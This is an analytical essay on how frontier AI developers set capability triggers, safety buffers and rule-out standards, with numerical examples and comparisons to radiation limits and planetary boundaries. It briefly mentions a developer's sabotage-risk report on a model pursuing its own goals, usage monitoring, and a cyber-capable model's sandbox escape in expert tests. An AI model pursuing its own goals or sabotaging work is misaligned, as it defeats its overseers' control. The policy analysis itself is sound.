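At c = 3 the benefit of A equals its cost, so acting a week early or late makes almost no difference. The gap then widens each week, so doubling the delay from half a year to a year more than quadruples the net loss. Acting early causes a smaller net loss than acting late by the same amount of time, because a loss that doubles every year grows faster above the trigger than it shrinks below it.

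Being late costs much more if the danger has a step. Suppose that the loss follows the same curve but also jumps by a billion dollars a year at c = 3, perhaps because models at that level can do something that no earlier model could. Package B would then be the right response, but the figures here are for A alone so that they can be compared with the earlier ones. Going without A now costs a further 500 million dollars a year, starting on the day the developer passes the trigger. A developer that is one month late loses about 42 million dollars, compared with about 0.1 million on the smooth curve. If it is half a year late, it loses about 254 million instead of 3.9 million.

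Drawing a fixed line is therefore most hazardous where danger jumps, the only case in which some critics say a line makes sense. There the developer has to know where the step is or stay well clear of it, whereas a line that is only roughly in the right place does little harm when the risk rises smoothly.

Delay can still be expensive on a smooth curve if the curve is steep. If the loss grew tenfold every year instead of doubling, adopting A six months after it became worthwhile would cost about 18 million dollars, and adopting it a year late would cost about 116 million. A task with many steps that must all succeed can produce a stretch of curve this steep. A very steep smooth curve is hard to tell from a step, and the difference hardly matters for placing a trigger.

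Large errors are expensive even on the gentler curve, and a developer has a reason to make one. American courts often judge negligence by the Hand formula, which is close to the rule for adopting a safeguard. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* states that failing to avoid a risk is negligent when the burdens of avoiding it add up to less than the expected losses. It observes that these burdens and losses usually fall on several people, and that lawyers rarely explain why the sums are the right things to compare. An AI developer pays for most of its safeguards, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from an attack. If the developer counted only a tenth of the loss as its own, it would adopt A at about c = 6.3, more than three years late. The delay would cost nearly 400 million dollars in total, far more than a slight error in the capability tests would.

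### Harm that nobody can undo

The example treats a 1 percent chance of losing a billion dollars as equal to a certain loss of 10 million. That is reasonable for losses that people can repair or insure, but not for a pandemic. One simple response is to give catastrophic losses more weight. If each dollar of loss counts as four, A becomes worthwhile at c = 1 instead of 3, and B takes over at about c = 4 instead of 6. Both triggers come two years earlier, but the risk curve is as smooth as before.

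Irreversible decisions also differ from irreversible harms. Suppose that publishing a model's weights, which can't be undone, would bring benefits of 60 million dollars a year, and that the harm is equally likely to be 20 million or 90 million a year. The average harm is 55 million, so publishing now looks slightly worthwhile, with an average gain of 50 million dollars over ten years. But suppose a year of testing would show which figure is right. A developer that waited could publish only if the harm was 20 million. It would have an even chance of gaining 40 million dollars a year for nine years, or 180 million on average, so it should wait.

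If the same developer offered the model through its own servers, it could release the model now and withdraw it if the bad news came, gaining 185 million dollars on average. The model is equally dangerous either way, but the developer needs more confidence before publishing the weights because it can't undo that. This is a reason to set lower triggers for publishing weights than for hosted access, and to set both lower than a simple comparison of average costs would suggest.

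It also makes the table of misplaced triggers less reassuring. The 3.9 million dollar cost of being half a year late is an average. In most cases nothing happens during those six months, but in a few there is a disaster. The developer can't learn from such a disaster and then move the trigger, as a road authority can after a few crashes at a junction. Someone who doubts where the trigger belongs should therefore err on the early side, whether or not the danger comes in steps.

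### Radiation limits

Radiation dose limits, like the two-degree climate target, are fixed numbers on a gradual scale. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body whose recommendations most countries broadly follow, assumes that the added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, down to zero. Epidemiologists can't confirm this at very low doses, where any effect would be too small to separate from ordinary cancer rates. If the assumption is right, no dose is perfectly safe and the danger doesn't jump at any dose.

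The Commission still recommends limits of 20 millisieverts a year for workers, averaged over five years, and 1 millisievert a year for the public from regulated sources. (A millisievert measures dose by its likely harm to the body, and people receive two or three a year from natural sources.) The Commission's rough estimate is that every thousand millisieverts adds a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer, so a year at the workers' limit adds about a 1 in 1,000 chance. American regulators accept the same proportional model but allow workers 50 millisieverts a year. Two authorities can agree on how risk rises with dose and still set different limits, because a limit also depends on how much risk each will tolerate.

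Some effects of radiation, such as skin burns, come closer to a step in danger because they appear only above a fairly high dose. But the annual limit on a worker's whole-body dose is far below that level, and its main purpose is to limit cancer, for which the Commission assumes no step.

Employers must also keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even when everyone is under the limit. A plant whose workers receive 15 millisieverts a year can be at fault if some cheap shielding would bring them down to 5. British nuclear regulators have a similar arrangement with two explicit thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

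This is a better design than a bare trigger. The fixed limit rules out the worst cases, and the duty to go lower acts as the adjustable safeguard, requiring more protection wherever it is cheap. The duty also makes it harder to argue that the limit gives false reassurance, since people who must keep reducing a dose below the limit will find it hard to believe that every dose below it is safe. An AI policy could likewise require developers to take cheap precautions within each tier. The difficulty would be measurement, since no instrument records the risk from a model the way a worker's badge records a dose.

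### The planetary boundaries dispute

Environmental scientists have had an argument similar to the one about tiers. In 2009, 28 scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed planetary boundaries, which are limits on human pressure on nine processes that keep the Earth stable, such as the climate, the ozone layer and biodiversity. They said humanity has a "safe operating space" if it stays within all nine limits. One limit was ten extinctions a year per million species.

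Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, attacked that limit with arguments that a critic of AI tiers could borrow. They took the framework to rest on tipping points, thresholds beyond which the environment shifts rapidly into a much worse state, and found no evidence of one for global biodiversity. They also saw no reason why a certain rate of extinction should cause a worldwide collapse. Polynesian settlers wiped out so many Hawaiian species that the global extinction rate would have been exceptional at the time, yet no worldwide collapse followed. Rockström's group had conceded that not every process has such a threshold, and Montoya, Donohue and Pimm replied that without one the limits were "entirely arbitrary". They also feared moral hazard, because people who hear of a safe space may conclude that they can keep depleting nature until they reach its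 edge.

Rockström and two co-authors denied the premise within weeks of the article appearing online. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (2017), they wrote that they assume most of the nine processes, including biodiversity, have no global threshold. Even where the evidence does support a threshold, they set the boundary at a different point. They also pointed out that their critics were inconsistent, because Montoya and his colleagues had praised the international targets of protecting 17 percent of the world's land and 10 percent of its oceans, which are fixed numbers not based on a tipping point.

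That reply soundly answers the presupposition complaint, but its image was less helpful. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm quote them in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* as saying that if the tipping point is a cliff, the boundary is the "fence near the cliff". This suggests that there is a cliff, though they had just said that they assume none for most of the processes. The exchange ended with *A doubly frustrating exchange* (2018), in which Rockström, Richardson and Steffen accused the other side of personal attacks and referred them to a table of definitions from 2015.

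The denial doesn't adequately answer the charge of arbitrariness. When the curve is smooth, its shape alone can't determine where the threshold should be. In the two-package example, the threshold depended on the cost of the packages, and in the variant with a ceiling, it depended on how much loss the developer would tolerate. Rockström, Donges and colleagues (2024), in *Planetary Boundaries guide humanity’s future on Earth*, say that tipping points inform some boundaries and gradually increasing risk informs others, such as those for land and fresh water. They also say that they set boundaries on purely biophysical grounds, without considering human needs or feasibility. But biophysics can only show how fast a risk rises, not how much risk is acceptable.

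Because of uncertainty, each boundary is set cautiously, at the low end of a zone of increasing risk, and a second line marks the start of high risk. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million and the high-risk line is 450; the actual level was 417 in the 2023 assessment. Choosing the low end is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how much risk to accept, not a fact about the atmosphere. AI developers are open to the same criticism. A company may set a trigger where danger rises smoothly, without claiming that it jumps there, but it should then tell the public what level of risk, or what trade-off, it used to choose that point. The leading developers say little about either.

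Nine years of denials have not stopped people from reading the boundary as a tipping point. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman (2026), in *Out of Africa comes no support for global biodiversity catastrophes*, still write of a boundary "with its expected tipping point". They examined 1,623 series of counts of African animals and found that in the series with at least seven counts, populations on average grew or stayed roughly level. A widely quoted index implies that they should have fallen by about 3 percent a year. This is useful evidence against a collapse, but Rockström's group says that its boundary doesn't predict one. Supporters of the framework can encourage the same misreading. Globaïa writes in *A Living Field Guide* (2026), a popular guide to the boundaries, that seven of the nine systems have "crossed the line that keeps them safe". Even when people explain carefully that they have drawn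 a line on a smooth curve, both supporters and opponents may read it as the point where a sudden change begins.

### When a rule should follow a smooth quantity

Lawyers face a more general version of the problem, and the legal scholar Adam Kolber gave them terms for it in his 2014 article "Smooth and Bumpy Laws". He treats a law as a relationship between an input, such as how blameworthy someone is, and an output, such as a prison sentence. Kolber (2016) explains in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* that the relationship is smooth when a gradual change in the input brings a gradual change in the output, as with a dimmer switch. It is bumpy when a small change in the input can make a large difference to the output. He accepts that the law must draw lines but argues that crossing one need not have such large effects. For example, a court could give someone who barely commits a crime a sentence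 that reflects how little they crossed the line.

Tiers are bumpy in Kolber's sense, and his *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2020) argues that smoothing a law makes people less vulnerable to a line in the wrong place. This is compatible with the finding that a slightly misplaced trigger costs little overall, because the cost falls unevenly. In the example, package A costs about as much as it saves when the model is near the trigger, so a small error hardly affects society as a whole. But the developer just above the line pays 40 million dollars a year, while its rival just below pays nothing. In criminal law this unequal treatment is the main injustice, because the law's output is years of someone's life. For AI companies it is a smaller wrong, though a regulator that imposed triggers by law would have to take it seriously.

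Some discontinuities are hard to remove. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, finds the law full of them, even though it values proportionality. She starts from the view that smooth relationships are better, then sets out the obstacles to them. One is that lawyers can dispute how to classify the inputs and outputs, and developers have the same trouble with "capability" and "safeguard". A smooth rule needs an input that someone can measure on a fine scale and an output that someone can vary by degrees. Speeding fines can follow such a rule because both speed and the size of a fine meet these conditions. Developers can vary a classifier's strictness by degrees, but no one can yet measure a model's danger on a fine scale.

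The measurement problem gives tiers an advantage that doesn't depend on safeguards being lumpy. Suppose a developer at c = 4 overestimates the loss by a factor of two. With an adjustable safeguard and k at 400 million dollars, it would choose a strength of 80 percent instead of 40. The mistake would cost it 32 million dollars a year, which would cancel the whole benefit of the safeguard. A developer choosing between packages A and B would still correctly pick A after making the same mistake. Near a trigger, the mistake could lead it to pick the wrong package, but in the middle of a tier it can misjudge the risk badly and still pick the right one.

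## Safety margins below the trigger

A developer that misjudges a model close to a trigger can end up with the wrong safeguards. To guard against this, it can build in a safety buffer by setting its tests to trigger while the model is still some distance below the level that worries the developer. A buffer also suggests a reply to the objection about smooth risk. If the developer acts well before the line, it may not matter much that the danger rises gradually on both sides of it.

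A buffer has to allow for the possibility that the tests underestimate the model, that the model becomes more capable after the test because the developer trains it further or users find better ways to prompt it, and that the developer needs months to build the safeguards. Toxicologists, who face similar uncertainties, often give each one its own factor. They take the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals, divide it by ten in case people are more sensitive than animals, and divide by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. The leading AI developers have used either a single number to cover all their uncertainties or no number.

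### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method is twice as efficient, a model needs only half the training compute to reach the same effective compute. Anthropic wanted a buffer because a model could overshoot the level of concern between one test and the next. This could happen because Anthropic trains models in a few distinct sizes and because serious tests are slow, partly since testers may have to give the model extra training first.

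The company designed its tests to fire "at slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about". It aimed for a sixfold buffer and promised to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If the level of concern corresponds to 600 units of effective compute, the tests should fire at 100. A model at 99 units would not set them off, but it would be tested again at 396 units and would set them off then, while still a third below the level of concern. The interval between tests has to be shorter than the buffer, because if the same model went untested until it had grown sevenfold, it would already be past 600 units.

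If a model triggered a test and the safeguards for storing the more dangerous model were ready, Anthropic would turn them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. If the test turned out to be too cautious and the model was clearly not close to the danger, the company could write new tests, but had to update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the next level's safeguards for storing it were in place. If the model had already passed the level of concern, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

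### How much time the buffer buys

A multiple of effective compute doesn't tell a developer how many months it has. For that it needs a growth rate. In a footnote to its July 2026 policy, Anthropic uses an example in which compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold a year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. This is an illustration and not a measurement, but it makes a convenient starting point. At that rate, growth by a factor of F takes

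12 × ln F / ln 9 months

so a sixfold buffer lasts about 9.8 months and a fourfold testing interval about 7.6. A model that stays just under the line at one test therefore has only about 2.2 months left at the next before it reaches the level of concern.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Sixfold buffer lasts | Fourfold interval lasts | Least time left at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 9.8 months | 7.6 months | 2.2 months |
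| 35 times | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 81 times | 4.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |
| 1,000 times | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 0.7 months |

The second row uses a rough estimate for 2018 to 2024 from Anthropic's March 2025 policy. The estimate multiplies a factor of 4.2 for more compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal 3 for improvements made after the main training. The 81-fold row is the 2026 policy's example of progress at double the ninefold pace, and 1,000-fold is roughly what the 2025 policy meant by a dramatic acceleration. If AI systems speed up AI research, a buffer fixed in compute will last fewer months, just when the developer needs more time.

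Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. If effective compute grew at a steady ninefold a year and these tests were equally thorough, the next test would come before the fourfold rule required one, with at least 6.8 months of margin left. The fourfold rule matters most when growth is uneven. A single large training run might multiply effective compute by four in a few weeks, and the remaining factor of 1.5 could then be used up in days.

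Whether 2.2 months is enough depends on how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose they take six months, and the developer starts work when a test fires. With the fourfold interval and ninefold growth, the test fires between 2.2 and 9.8 months before the model reaches the level of concern. The safeguards would be ready between 3.8 months early and 3.8 months late, and would be late about half the time unless the developer paused. The 2023 policy required a pause, but the 2026 policy promises a delay only in specified cases, so early warning matters more now.

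In practice, safeguards can take longer than six months. According to the 2023 policy, Anthropic was already preparing its next set, which it switched on twenty months later, in May 2025. That is about twice as long as the buffer lasts, though Anthropic might well have moved faster if a model had reached the trigger during that time.

The worst case also leaves little room for errors in the tests. If the tests underestimate a model by more than a factor of 1.5 in effective compute, the model could pass the level of concern before any test detects it. Anthropic informally estimates that a year of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning is worth a factor of three, so testing with methods a year out of date would exceed that margin. The 2023 policy made some separate allowance for this by counting any capability that extra training could bring out for less than 1 percent of the original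 training cost. But in October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind used the same factor of six in its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, but with less slack. It planned "early warning evaluations" that would flag when a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. According to a footnote, Google had to be confident that the tests would flag a model before it came within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level.

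It also aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The compute interval was therefore as large as the buffer. In the earlier example, a model at 99 units would next be tested at 594, and at ninefold growth it would reach 600 less than two days later. The sixfold distance was a minimum, so tests that triggered earlier would have left more time, but the framework didn't promise that extra time. A forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, points out that even the testing interval was an "aim" and not a commitment.

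Google's current framework, version 3.1, gives no multiple for its "alert thresholds". According to Google, they should flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and they can be based on expert judgement as well as test results. Google does the full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case that its risk is acceptable. Google may also test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer. This flexibility addresses a weakness of the fixed multiple, which stays the same even as the time it represents gets shorter, but it leaves outsiders with no figure to hold Google to.

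Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the model turns out to be far from the critical level and its risks are still acceptable. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed much the same. Developers need some rule like this because crude tests will give false alarms. But it means the developer decides whether an alarm is false just when a real one would be expensive. Anthropic at least had to change a public document, with its board's approval, before it could continue training.

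### Why Anthropic dropped the number

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer after thirteen months, when it rewrote its policy in October 2024. It explained that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to predict precisely what buffer a model needs.

The buffer is hard to apply because it is defined in compute, while a test measures performance. To place a test six times below the level of concern, a developer has to know what score on today's model would imply that a model with six times the effective compute would be dangerous, and nobody has trained that larger model yet. In the simulated attack with 32 steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the whole attack in about 3 percent of attempts. If six times the compute halved its failure rate on each step, it would succeed about 19 percent of the time. If the failure rate fell to a fifth,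 it would succeed about 52 percent of the time. Today's test result is the same in both cases, but a developer worried about a success rate of 50 percent should act now in the second and could wait in the first.

This helps explain why Anthropic never designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead. Its defence, that capabilities were improving smoothly, is reasonable, but a developer can size a buffer well only where capability rises predictably with compute. A buffer would be more valuable if danger jumped without warning, but test scores would not show how far away the jump was.

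Under the revised policy, Anthropic had to make a case that each model was "sufficiently far" from every trigger. A full assessment was due when a model's performance in risky domains had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Anthropic said the old three-month limit had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. The latest round had still finished three days late.

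Some margin remained. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a trigger unless there were surprising advances in widely available techniques for improving it. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had reached the trigger. This requirement left some headroom in case a customer or a thief modified the model in the months after testing. Staff also had to forecast informally how the results would change before the next assessment. If a model was only just below a trigger, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

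This was probably a more honest account of what the company could do. A number that nobody can measure gives little protection, and dropping it let testers use their best current methods instead of a list fixed in advance. But because the policy had specified a sixfold buffer, Anthropic could report in 2024 that it had fallen short. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to stay "sufficiently far" from the trigger.

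### Margins in Europe's code and in expert advice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety margin. Developers can follow the Code or show another way that they comply with the EU AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Code's safety chapter covers only models that the Act treats as posing a systemic risk.

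According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the chapter calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment just before release. In the full assessment, developers compare each systemic risk with preset tiers, allow for the effect of their safeguards, and quantify a safety margin. The margin has to reflect gaps and limitations in earlier evaluations and the risk that the safeguards fail.

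Anthropic and Google did not build this allowance for failing safeguards into their buffers. In the formula for added attacks, a buffer in effective compute guards against mistakes about p, the help the model gives an attacker, but not against mistakes about s, the share of attempts the safeguards stop. If a developer thinks its safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100 and they stop only 95, the remaining risk is five times what it expected, however early it tested the model.

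The Code also gives developers a practical reason to keep a wide margin. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) often expects state-of-the-art methods but allows a less advanced one where it can "conclusively" rule the risk out. Exam questions might be enough for a model far below the next tier, while a model just below it would need slow and expensive trials. But following the Code's format does not guarantee safety. METR (2025) wrote a template policy based mainly on this chapter, with a section for risk tiers, and warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

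The most direct advice on margins comes from a University of California, Berkeley paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). It lists "adequate margins of safety" first among its recommendations for setting thresholds. Like the Code, it says the margins should cover uncertainty about both the risk and the safeguards. It also recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds and erring on the side of safety while data are scarce.

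They write that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may suggest only a very broad range of plausible values and no clear line, which makes it hard to say what margin is "adequate". A margin wide enough to cover the whole range could put the trigger below the capabilities of models already on sale. A narrower margin means accepting some chance that the model is already over the limit, and somebody has to decide how large a chance.

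### What a buffer does on a smooth curve

Suppose first that the danger jumps at the level of concern. If the developer puts safeguards in place before its model reaches that level, it avoids the jump, and it makes little difference whether it acted two months early or ten. A buffer works well here, as long as the developer has some idea where the jump is.

If risk rises smoothly, there is no jump to avoid, so acting early only lowers the risk the developer accepts before acting. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the sixfold buffer corresponds to 9.8 months. If the risk also doubles every year, a model that far short of the level of concern poses about 57 percent of the risk at that level, so the buffer reduces the accepted risk by about 43 percent. If the test triggers action only 2.2 months before that level, the reduction is about 12 percent. If the risk instead grows tenfold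 a year, the two reductions are 85 and 35 percent.

These reductions are worth having, but a lower trigger would achieve them too. A developer with a level of concern at 600 units and a sixfold buffer behaves like one with a trigger at 100 units and no buffer. The misallocation complaint therefore still applies at the new line. In the earlier example with five would-be attackers a year, a 43 percent reduction moves the line from a p of 10 percent to about 5.7 percent. A model just below the line then adds one attack every three and a half years instead of every two, which is still nearly a hundred times the risk that a model just above the line adds.

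A buffer can slightly increase losses when the curve is smooth and the trigger is in the right place. In the example with two packages of safeguards, package A became worthwhile at a capability of 3, and capability rose by one a year. Suppose that effective compute grows ninefold a year, that the developer tests after every fourfold increase, and that package A is ready to switch on. Without a buffer, the developer adopts A up to 7.6 months late, at an average net loss of about 2.1 million dollars. With a sixfold buffer, it adopts A between 2.2 and 9.8 months early, and the average net loss is about 3.4 million dollars.

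The result changes if the loss also jumps by a billion dollars a year at the trigger. Going without the buffer then costs a further 158 million dollars on average, so the buffer is worth its extra 1.4 million if the chance of such a jump is more than about 1 percent. A developer that believes the risk is almost certainly smooth may still want a buffer because it can't rule out a step. It also has good reason to want a buffer on a smooth curve if its tests tend to underestimate models or its safeguards take months to build.

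A buffer doesn't show how much risk remains below the threshold, however, and company policies can obscure the question. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google considers a model acceptable to develop and release if it has reached none of the listed levels, reasoning that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. If risk rises smoothly with capability, a model just below the lowest level contributes almost as much as one just above it. The rule therefore depends heavily on what "substantially" means and on where Google set that level.

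Google's lower, tracked levels reduce this misallocation more than its alert thresholds do, because a tracked level can divide a large step into two smaller ones, while an alert threshold only gives early warning of the next step. Flynn, King and Dragan say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated April 2026) that the new levels help Google spot less extreme risks sooner. A model that reaches a tracked level needs a review of its remaining risk, and Google applies proportionate safeguards.

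A buffer also can't show that the developer chose the right level of concern to measure from. A company could double both its buffer and its level of concern and still act at the same point as before. Raman and colleagues observe that capability thresholds can include a tolerance for risk without stating it, and a buffer makes that tolerance harder to see. If a company says it acts at a sixth of some level of concern, readers still don't know how much danger it thinks there is at that level, or how much it is prepared to accept at the point where it acts.

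## Acting when a model cannot be shown to be below the trigger

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its sixfold buffer with a rule-out standard, which its *Activating ASL3 Protections* summarizes. Under a rule-out standard, the developer applies the safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the trigger, or in Anthropic's case "sufficiently far below" it.

A trigger specifies a level of capability, but not how sure the developer must be that a model has reached it before acting. Suppose tests imply a 30 percent chance that a model has passed the trigger. A developer that waits for proof, and acts only at 95 percent, would leave the safeguards off, while one that follows a rule-out standard, and acts at 5 percent, would turn them on.

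A rule-out standard works rather like a buffer, because acting on less evidence has much the same effect as lowering the trigger. The size of the buffer depends on the tests. A developer with precise tests can release a model quite close to the trigger without the safeguards, while one with crude tests has to add them much sooner. This gives developers a reason to test well. If they instead waited for proof that a model had reached the trigger, they could delay the safeguards by testing badly.

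### The cases since 2025

Anthropic first acted on this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The trigger was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this trigger not to need stronger safeguards, but had improved on some of the weapons tests. Anthropic decided to have those safeguards ready for its next top model, whether or not it had shown that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for the safeguards, so it switched them on and kept testing.

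The package included classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the weights. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the trigger. It released a related model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them because that model's gains were more modest.

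A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached the trigger differs from one the company treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, so an attacker would hardly notice a difference. But the company can withdraw a precaution more easily than a finding, and when it acts as a precaution, it has not told anyone that the model is dangerous.

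OpenAI has made similar decisions about its High level. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. OpenAI still describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, which leaves open whether the model reached that level.

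That same month, Anthropic was trying to rule out its next triggers for Claude Opus 4.6. One was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's test scores had roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could simply rule this trigger out, so the company relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None thought that Opus 4.6, with the software tools it had or would soon have, could fully replace such a researcher, though some thought it could with powerful enough tools. In one automated test, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance.

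Because the sample is only sixteen employees, as many as 17 percent of similar employees might say yes even when nobody surveyed does. The survey also measures employees' opinions rather than the model itself. Ruling out the higher weapons trigger was also "less clear" than Anthropic would have liked. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made errors that would have ruined the work, but the company admitted that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers would be and what they would need.

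Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither trigger. The rule-out standard requires more than this, namely that a model be far enough below the triggers, and the company thought it plausible that models with very good tools were close to the research trigger. It dealt with part of the problem by meeting that trigger's two requirements anyway. Opus 4.6 already had the required security. The other requirement was a written case that the company had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". In the resulting report, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible".

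The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic has no plan for when expert judgement is the only defence left. The sabotage report is at least part of a plan, since it lets the company protect against a capability without first settling whether the model has it. The report does not do this for the higher weapons trigger, where Anthropic still relied on its own judgement that the model was below it.

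OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case because the company later reached a finding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that internal tests and expert assessments had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

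OpenAI immediately tightened security around Astra, paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra's training runs and tests were still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

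On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

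This evidence is much stronger than a staff survey, but the finding still took some judgement, because the definition requires success against "many" critical systems and the expert-led tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. But by the time of the finding, OpenAI had already spent more than three weeks strengthening and testing its safeguards for the model.

### The grey zone

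The grey zone is the range of capability in which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Astra spent 25 days between "cannot rule out" and a finding. For help with biological weapons, Anthropic still had no finding nine months after it released Opus 4. In February 2026 it called the problem a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either.

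Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, regards the grey zone as a flaw in the original idea. The early proposals assumed a single moment when a model became dangerous and the developer could prove it. This moment would come early enough that companies avoided imposing much risk, but late enough that they had a realistic chance of persuading governments to act. He now calls it "a mistake to imagine that there was a single 'risk line'" with both properties. He thinks there could be a vast gap between the point where a company can no longer make a convincing case that risks are low and the point where it can make a convincing case that they are high.

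The grey zone he admits to would exist even if the danger jumped at an exact level of capability, because the developer still would not know which side of the jump its model was on. His admission therefore does not concede that risk is smooth. The width of the zone depends mostly on how good the evidence is. With perfect tests, there would be no doubt about the model's level even if the danger rose smoothly, though people could still disagree about how much risk that level posed.

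### A laboratory trial of novices

A direct way to narrow the zone is to give novices a model and see what they can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The first group, of 76, could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

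The participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no protocols or advice. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

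Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because very few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there was none.

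On other measures, models seemed to help modestly. About 69 percent of the people with models completed the cell task, compared with 55 percent of those without, though chance could explain that difference. The group with models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

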